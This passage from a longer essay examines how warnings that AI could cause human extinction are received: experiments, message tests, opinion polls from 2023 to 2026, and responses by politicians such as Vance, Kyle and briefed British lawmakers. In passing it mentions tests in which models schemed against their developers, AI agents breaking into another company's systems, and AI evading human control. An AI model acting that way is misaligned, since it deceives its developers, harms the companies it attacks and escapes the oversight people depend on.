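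The best argument for the hypothesis concerns institutions, and it could hold even if newspaper readers care as much about bias as before. Newspapers have limited pages, legislative committees have limited hearing days, and foundations have limited budgets. When people persuade these institutions to put extinction first, less time and money is left for people already harmed by software, who are usually poorer and less well connected than the executives who sign statements about extinction. The executives may also gain, since rules for hypothetical systems cost their companies little today. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible in this way.

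*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick a favourable comparison after seeing the results.

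### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not differ between groups. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the experiment is less like ordinary life, in which people also see headlines like those claiming the world had two years left.

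Participants then rated statements about extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits. The ratings covered capability (whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome), likelihood (how likely the outcome was within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). The first experiment, in February 2024, measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed ability with probability, so they measured likelihood and impact in May and all three in June.

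People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but the evidence for that rise was weak. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

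| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

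A p-value is the chance of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some would appear significant by chance. Only one of the seven effects is negative. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the effect deserves more attention than the paper's title gives it. People who have just read about the end of humanity may well find a biased hiring program less important, which would be a small example of distraction.

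The drop did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for impact in that experiment was 0.45, which implies a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points on the ten-point scale, so a fall of more than 0.2 points is unlikely. The May and June results differ by more than chance alone would easily explain. Half of the May participants were British, while all of the June participants were American. The May participants also rated only one statement per category, while the June participants rated every statement. Either difference could have affected the results. The May drop was less than half a point out of ten, and the perceived likelihood of present harms rose, if anything, in the same experiment.

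The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop worrying about bias or misinformation. Hoes did not seem to be trying to defend people who make extinction claims, since she called their scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, responded that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that he did not think the political version of the argument had come true either. In his view, Biden's 2023 executive order had helped both campaigners against present harms and those focused on extinction.

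The experiments did not test that political version, since Hoes and Gilardi did not observe editors dividing up pages or legislators planning hearings. Other evidence on newsrooms is indirect, because counts of articles cannot show what editors would have printed otherwise. The control group is also a problem, because by 2024 its members had lived through a year of stories about AI and extinction. If those stories had already distracted the public, they had distracted the control group too, and the comparison would not show it. The paper also reports the test in only one direction, and does not report whether reading about jobs makes people worry less about extinction. That would be useful to know because officials such as Richard Blumenthal answered questions about extinction by talking about jobs.

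In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings show only that participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, and that they rated the impact of the two about the same. Someone who thinks biased software is certain and extinction has a one-in-ten chance would also rate the present harm as more likely, but might still be very worried about extinction.

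### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would make Americans go beyond worrying and sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

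Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children and, some way behind, weapons of mass destruction. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers therefore overstate the result in their abstract when they call it the weakest theme "across all demographics", a claim that the Centre for Future Generations' summary page, *From catastrophic to concrete*, repeats.

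A simple score for such a test is the number of times people chose a message as best, minus the times they chose it as worst, divided by the times they saw it. This method, called maximum difference scaling, separates messages better than ordinary ratings do because people cannot rate everything highly. But the scores are relative, so one theme would have come last whether all 18 messages moved people to protest or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", because they measured neither. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to pull down the whole mental health theme.

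They explain the result with *terror management theory*, according to which reminders of death make people defend what they already believe. They also cite people's poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of any experience resembling an AI takeover. They admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Another explanation, from Witte's model, is the lack of a remedy that an ordinary person can believe in. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require showing people the same extinction message with and without such a remedy, which nobody seems to have done.

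Search data support the same conclusion as the message test. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but stayed rare, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" remained close to zero until August 2025, when news organisations reported on the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searching is weak evidence of political interest, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge, but the contrast between the two search patterns is large.

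The four researchers have a stake in the answer. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to raise public concern about AI, one for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe that AI could cause extinction and assume that the public must demand regulation. They write that warnings of "mortal danger" moved them personally, so the result was probably not the one they would have preferred, which makes it more credible. But it also supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children for rules, such as independent audits and safety tests, that would also guard against catastrophe. According to the distraction hypothesis, people who fear extinction draw attention away from present harms, but these researchers were planning to talk about present harms instead of extinction.

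### An evening at Harvard

The one study from 2026 that tested a live argument for the extinction claim has the same weakness as the Observatory's surveys. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) questioned people at a book talk at Harvard on 11 March. The speaker was Nate Soares, the paper's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky the year before. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

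Of about 180 people in the hall, 89 completed the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The 15 who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

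People who go to hear a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not representative of the public. Their initial estimate was about 50 percent, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey, answering a similar question without the assumption about companies, put the chance at 5 percent. There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares suggest that people truly changed their minds, since those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, but an hour with a persuasive speaker and a sympathetic audience could raise confidence by itself. The talk had a surprisingly small effect, raising the average estimate by about six points, which is within the range that the Observatory had recorded for single articles and short videos.

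### Worry without priority

Headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of the danger, but the extinction appeal ranked last in the message test. These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A person can believe a danger is real, worry about it, rank it above other problems, and act on it, but each of these can happen without the next. The Observatory's surveys and the Zurich experiments measured beliefs and concern, while the message test measured which of several appeals people thought would make them act. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their published article leaves out the result, so none of the published findings is about what people actually did.

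The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine's pollsters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

According to the magazine, 25 percent of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. Subtraction leaves about 2 percent of voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. Believing that AI will probably end the human race seems to have made people barely more likely to treat it as a leading political issue, though the figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat wider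 or could vanish.

It is unfair to say that these voters "don't care". Someone who can name only two issues may choose rent and health care because politicians can do something about them, as Witte's model would predict. Others may have told a pollster that extinction was likely without having thought about it much. Android Central (2025) ran a headline about most Americans expecting AI to destroy humanity, based on a Yahoo/YouGov poll, but 61 percent of the respondents also thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Such an AI could in principle kill everyone, but few people who claim that AI could cause extinction have that kind in mind.

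### Opinion polls from 2023 to October 2026

The longest series of polls comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In a follow-up that month, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46 percent in April to 43 percent in November (YouGov, 2023), and was 36 percent a year later, as MarketingProfs reported. It was 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June (YouGov, 2025).

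Concern was lower at the end of 2024 than in the spring of 2023, even though the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and the speeches by Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak all came in between. This makes it unlikely that official endorsement caused lasting public alarm. However, the first result may have been unusually high because YouGov conducted that poll five days after *TIME* published Yudkowsky's essay. The later polls sampled only one or two thousand people and each had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise in 2025 is only just larger than chance would explain.

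The question is also ambiguous. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out that "how concerned" can mean how worried people are given the odds, or how bad they think the outcome would be. When YouGov asked in another survey about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41 percent were concerned. Some of the concern about AI may therefore be general unease about technology.

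In the autumn of 2026, after executives and researchers at leading AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown or warned of extinction, several pollsters asked about the issue within a month. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Blaze reported the results in *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University published its survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. An Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* followed in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

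| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% likely (registered voters) |
| Public First for Politico, 13 to 15 September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
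| Ipsos for ABC and the *Washington Post*, October | Whether AI's growth brings a high risk of extinction | 33% high |

An editor could use this table to report that three in four Americans fear for human survival, or that one in three does. Most of the difference comes from the wording. "Could potentially threaten" is a very weak claim, and "somewhat concerned" is a mild response to it. When only the stronger answers are counted, the polls give similar results: 37 percent told Public First that the risk was significant or greater, 38 percent told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned, and 33 percent told Ipsos that the risk was high. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported under its headline that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", but 26 percent chose that answer, and the rest of the two-thirds thought the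 risk was greater.

Extinction still ranked well below other fears about AI. In the Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own, as in the extinction argument.

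The June and autumn figures suggest that belief in the danger grew, but the pollsters asked different questions, and The Argument surveyed only registered voters. The polls also cannot isolate the effect of news coverage. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. But real incidents had also occurred over the summer, including OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems, and the effect of such incidents is hard to separate from the effect of their coverage.

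Whatever caused the change, concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Ipsos found a similar gap in October, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

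Differences in values may explain the split, as in Dan Kahan's nanotechnology experiment. Conservatives may also have followed a Republican president who wanted AI built quickly. But when Public First grouped people by their 2024 vote, the same share of the left and the right, 17 percent, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

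## 2024 to August 2026: competition, security and private briefings for lawmakers

Americans' concern about AI ending humanity fell in 2024 and rose again in 2025. Over the same two years, senior officials in Washington and London talked less about AI safety and more about competition and national security. Politicians still discussed the extinction claim, but mostly in long interviews, in committees and among backbenchers in the British Parliament, whom campaigners briefed one at a time.

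### A signatory asks what the harm is

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), an assessment of a later British campaign, until late 2024 he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed such a statement. In 2023 Lieu also said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced AI systems and called for regulation.

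A year later he was co-chairing the House of Representatives' AI task force and was less convinced. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported him saying that maybe people should be scared, but that he wanted somebody to name "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before legislating. This was a fair request, since the statement he had signed contained nothing a legislator could write into a bill.

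Politico attributed this to lobbying. The task force's Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, had talked for months with IBM and its allies, and said more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were so dangerous. IBM had a commercial interest in those doubts, but its lobbyists could still be right that nobody had told Congress exactly what to prevent.

### Vance in Paris

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said AI safety had been the theme of an earlier conference and that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

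Vance argued that restricting AI now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and "unfairly benefit incumbents", since large companies can afford to comply with rules that ruin small ones. He said European privacy law, for example, costs smaller firms endless legal fees. He also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he objected to governments using AI rules to police opinion.

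His argument about incumbents is an indirect reply to the extinction claim, because the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement in 2023. If safety rules protect those companies from competitors, there is some reason to doubt the executives' motives for warning about extinction, but the danger could still be real.

Vance didn't say whether AI could kill everyone. He was talking about jobs when he said that AI "will never replace human beings", though the line sounds like a denial when quoted alone. The speech fits best under counter-risk, because he presented excessive regulation as the greater danger.

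News coverage differed in how much of Vance's position it included. The Washington Times (2025) quoted his line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." In an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) also quoted his caveat that not "all concerns about safety go out the window". The coverage still mentioned the fear of catastrophe, but attributed it to unnamed people. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reported that critics thought the international split over AI could set the stage for the downfall of human progress.

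### A safety institute becomes a security institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak had announced the institute in the October 2023 speech where he read out the extinction statement. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, its original task was much broader, ranging from social harms such as bias to the complete loss of human control.

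In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, not deciding what counted as discrimination or looking into freedom of speech. He also gave an economic reason, that businesses will only use technology they trust. Ten days later, he repeated the point about security in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, writing of "serious AI risks with security implications" (Kyle, 2025).

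The timing made it look as if Britain was trying to please Washington, especially since it had just joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Kyle could hardly have arranged a new criminal misuse team and a partnership with a defence laboratory in three days, so the plan must have been older than Vance's speech, though it may have been made after Trump's election. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

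The documents differ in how they treat the extinction claim. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the risks of people using AI for weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, but doesn't mention AI escaping human control. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, on how his company's chatbot could improve public services.

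In the speech, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". But a few minutes later he said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. Citing a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He told Parliament much the same about risks from the models on 24 February, in a statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2025).

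Kyle had dropped bias but kept loss of control, though a reporter who read only the press release would have concluded that the government had dropped the subject altogether. The word "safety" had covered both, so a politician who wanted to avoid disputes over speech and discrimination had reason not to use it. "Security" let Kyle talk about runaway AI to generals. Like the governments at Bletchley, he still said "catastrophic" rather than "extinction".

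People who worried about present harms did not get what they wanted either. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticized the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which it said carried their own security risks.

That June, the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By April 2026, when Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, gave a major speech on AI, the word "control" had also taken on a different meaning. The UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* is about British companies, chips and national power, and "control" there means Britain's control over a technology that other countries dominate.

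### Longer answers

Vance was less certain in May 2025, when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for an hour, mostly about immigration, trade and Catholicism (Douthat (2025), in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*). When they reached AI, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters with two endings, in one of which nearly everyone dies. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might then be subject to Chinese AI.

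In Paris, the rival danger had been a reason not to slow down. In Rome, a rival danger was again raised, but as a reason why slowing down might be impossible even if it were necessary. Many people who make the extinction claim fear something close to this.

A year later Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, and Vance praised it. Vance acknowledged that AI had downsides and said that the administration was trying to "balance that safety against innovation", according to The Dialog's *Magnificent humanity*. He suggested that "if we make it through this successfully", the church's moral leadership would be a large part of the reason, according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. By saying "if", he conceded that people might not make it through, but he didn't specify what failure would look like. He could have meant mass unemployment as easily as extinction.

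Members of Congress raised the subject themselves in June 2025, when the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI had to lead. They did so even though competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, until people knew it was safe. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked the witnesses whether the United States or another country might lose control of a superintelligent system that the whole world would then have to deal with.

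### Blunt titles and milder ones

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes extinction conditional on somebody building a superhuman AI, which restores a condition that Peter Doocy had replaced in the briefing room. It also drops the hedge in Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay, which called extinction only the "most likely result". In the text, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to systems built with anything like current techniques and understanding.

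Several reviewers objected to the certainty of the prediction. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed. Sigal Samuel, in Vox, treated the prediction as a worldview that its believers apply to the evidence, not a conclusion they draw from it. Reviewers took the prediction more seriously than people who had laughed at it, but they were not always kinder. *The Atlantic* published Adam Becker's review under a headline that called people who give such warnings "useful idiots".

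Jon Bateman interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and pressed him on an earlier step in his argument, whether people should take the companies' stated aims at face value. Soares replied that the leading companies never set out to make chatbots and were openly racing to build machines better than people at every mental task. Readers can check that part of his case against the companies' own announcements, but nobody can yet check the prediction in the title.

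Most of the officials who praised the book had left office. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in a comment for the publisher that he doubted AI would lead to extinction but that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so the comments are not a representative sample of official opinion. Shanahan's comment is still informative because it includes a disagreement that a publicist would have preferred to leave out.

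A month later the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The institute listed "potential human extinction" last among the concerns in the preamble, after lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security risks. People could therefore sign for different reasons, and an odd mixture did, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. By 2026 more than 136,000 people had signed, according to *Cheat sheet*, a card for volunteers who lobby legislators.

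This statement asked for a ban, and the chief executives who had signed the May 2023 sentence, which made no specific request, did not sign it. In July 2026, AI company staff gave their own letter a milder title, *Pacing the Frontier*, which refers to the speed of development rather than to death.

### What lawmakers knew

The fullest evidence on how politicians receive the extinction claim comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and wants them to accept the claim. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes meetings she held for the organisation between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

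She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mainly used chatbots for small tasks, such as help with a speech. Their offices could not make up for this lack of knowledge, because a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several of the people she met said that technology companies often lobbied them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

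García Martínez soon learned not to open with "AI poses an extinction risk", because the listener would ask how, and she felt she lacked the standing to answer. Instead, she handed over the 2023 statement with its list of signatories. Politicians scanned the page, and some were surprised that the people building the technology had signed. The signatures probably helped Ursula von der Leyen and Sunak in the same way.

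She also brought newspaper articles, and more often than not the politician asked to keep them. These officials were taking their cue partly from reporters, the reverse of the pattern described in Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis.

García Martínez records the objections she heard and how she met them.

| Objection | Her reply | How far the reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| Executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment | Independent scientists warn of it too, and some employees risked millions in shares to speak out | It weakens the charge of greed but does not show that the warners are right |
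| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Do boards always prevent harm? | Boards do fail, though that alone doesn't make failure likely here |
| ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes" | Concrete examples, such as tests in which models schemed against their developers | It answers the point about today's systems, but a test is not an escape |
| Governments could not even clean up social media | That is why they should act before release | It is a good argument about timing, but does not show that governments could succeed |
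| A machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It needs only a goal that differs from its developer's | It corrects a real mistake |

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that one politician stopped her halfway through an explanation and said, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Kim Witte's model of fear appeals predicts this difficulty, which arose even though legislators have more power over AI companies than almost anyone else. García Martínez began to mention possible next steps earlier in her meetings.

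### What they signed

In about the first 70 briefings, one in three lawmakers agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly. García Martínez describes this as acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. The text they signed is more careful. It begins with the statement that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. That is true, and a lawmaker who disagreed with them could sign it without lying.

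The signatories make one claim in their own voice, about security: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They then ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, which was in the governing Labour Party's manifesto.

Signing was therefore less risky than it sounds, though it still carried some risk. When ControlAI first showed the text to members and their staff, members and staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

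Supporters also paired extinction claims taken from others with first-hand claims about security elsewhere. In January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened a House of Lords debate on what he called "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He thanked ControlAI for help with his speech and began with a warning about AI systems that might evade human control, from a lecture by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The MI5 chief had also said in that lecture that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

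A retiring peer wrote for RUSI, a defence think tank, that superintelligence was a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war", and attributed the term "existential risk" to scientists and chief executives. After AI agents had carried out a hack on their own, an op-ed in PoliticsHome called for superintelligence to be treated as a national security priority and cited the same groups. Ministers who avoided the extinction claim used security language, but so did people who made it. The language may have helped those people persuade others, or it may only have made it easier for them to speak.

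Some supporters also backed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour member Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, drafted an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven members from three parties co-sponsored it. As lgonza reports, it would also oblige the government to examine superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. Sponsors have to defend the mechanism they propose, so sponsoring the amendment is stronger evidence of conviction than the hundred signatures.

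### What one in three means

Lawmakers who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are not typical lawmakers. Let B be the event that a lawmaker accepts a briefing and S the event that he or she would sign after hearing the case. Then, for all the lawmakers ControlAI wrote to,

P(S) = P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | not B) × P(not B).

García Martínez's figure of one in three is an estimate of the share of briefed lawmakers who signed. In her 2025 account, she doesn't say how many people ignored or refused her invitations. If, for illustration, one in five accepted and the rest would have signed half as often, the share for everyone invited would be 20 percent. If the rest would never have signed, it would be under 7 percent.

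The sample probably became more favourable as the campaign grew. García Martínez writes that after 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they began to introduce their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, and about 48.5 percent of people who had not supported it before a briefing did so afterwards, by lgonza's count. The advocates may have become more persuasive, but lawmakers also introduce colleagues who are likely to agree, and the introduction reassures those colleagues that signing is safe.

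The briefings cannot explain all the signatures. lgonza counts more than 160 meetings. Even if about 160 were first briefings of people who had not yet signed, 48.5 percent of them would be roughly 78 supporters. That leaves over 40 who signed by email or before their meeting started. Those people responded to a request, a list of names or a colleague, not to an adviser's explanation of the argument in a meeting.

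All these accounts come from interested parties. García Martínez was judging her own work. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. The number of signatures is trustworthy because a politician whose name was wrongly included would complain. The explanation for the signatures is much less trustworthy, because nobody briefed a comparable group of lawmakers on another subject or asked such a group to sign without a briefing.

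The total of 125 is also modest. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, so about 7 percent of the 650 members of the Commons had signed. Hardly any ministers heard ControlAI's case. lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and roughly one with ControlAI. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like, because ControlAI had concentrated on backbenchers.

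In the United States, ControlAI advertises that it has briefed "over 100" members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, but according to lgonza, 18 of these people were members and the rest were staff from more than 90 offices. An advocate who writes as Orpheus describes holding some 50 to 70 similar meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, when the extinction statement appeared (Orpheus and hath, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*). Staff decide much of what a legislator reads, but their interest in a briefing does not mean the legislator endorses it.

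### Officials who had not asked for a briefing

Surveys avoid part of the selection problem, since officials can fill in a questionnaire about AI without being interested in extinction. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They report in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) that many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which matches what García Martínez found in Britain.

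The main dangers these officials expected were surveillance, misinformation and political polarization. A majority supported government oversight, and Republican support rose from a minority to a majority between the two surveys. The results show that officials can come to favour regulating AI without anyone persuading them that it might kill everyone. Local officials have little reason to think about superintelligence, however, so the surveys cannot show what a senator would say about it.

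One experiment on legislators exists, but it did not test the extinction claim. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some received a story, others expert information, and the researchers recorded who engaged. The stories drew about as much engagement as the expert information. That result is consistent with García Martínez's preference for memorable lines over technical detail, although following a link does not show that a legislator agreed with the material.

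By January 2026, the House of Lords Library had published a neutral briefing paper for peers on the extinction claim. The library reported that some capabilities an AI system would need to evade human control were improving, and that experts disagreed about when, "if ever", loss of control would become a significant risk.

### Private rooms and podiums

White House spokespeople deferred, while between a third and a half of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed in private signed a statement about extinction. This comparison doesn't show that officials take the danger more seriously off camera, because the circumstances differed in other ways. The lawmakers were backbenchers and peers, who, unlike a press secretary, can sign a statement without committing a government. They also had 45 minutes and a list of eminent names to consider, whereas Jean-Pierre had to respond to a joke within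 a few seconds.

By signing, they also made their endorsement public. García Martínez relies on their signatures because she distrusts what politicians tell her in person. She writes that they are too polite to call an argument stupid. If anything, this politeness makes private agreement less reliable than public agreement.

Comparing the same person in two settings is a better method, as it was with Tony Blair's interviews. Vance was more open to the possibility of losing control of AI in his long conversation with Douthat than in his Paris speech, but Douthat had asked him about it and nobody in Paris did. Kyle gave his strongest warning in a speech to the world's defence ministers, while his department's press release for the same day left it out. Time, preparation and the freedom to choose one's words seem to matter more than privacy, though two politicians are too few to establish a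 rule.

A proper test would ask similar officials the same question and randomly assign them to answer on camera or in confidence. Nobody seems to have run one. The closest evidence is that members and staff told ControlAI no one would sign, and they were wrong. They knew Parliament far better than the campaigners did, but they overestimated how much their colleagues would mind the word "extinction".

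## September to December 2026: the question reaches the president

On 8 September 2026 a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Two days later reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he said he had none. Within a week he called such fears a hoax, and before the end of the month he and the heads of large technology companies signed an accord on controlling AI.

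### A resignation becomes news

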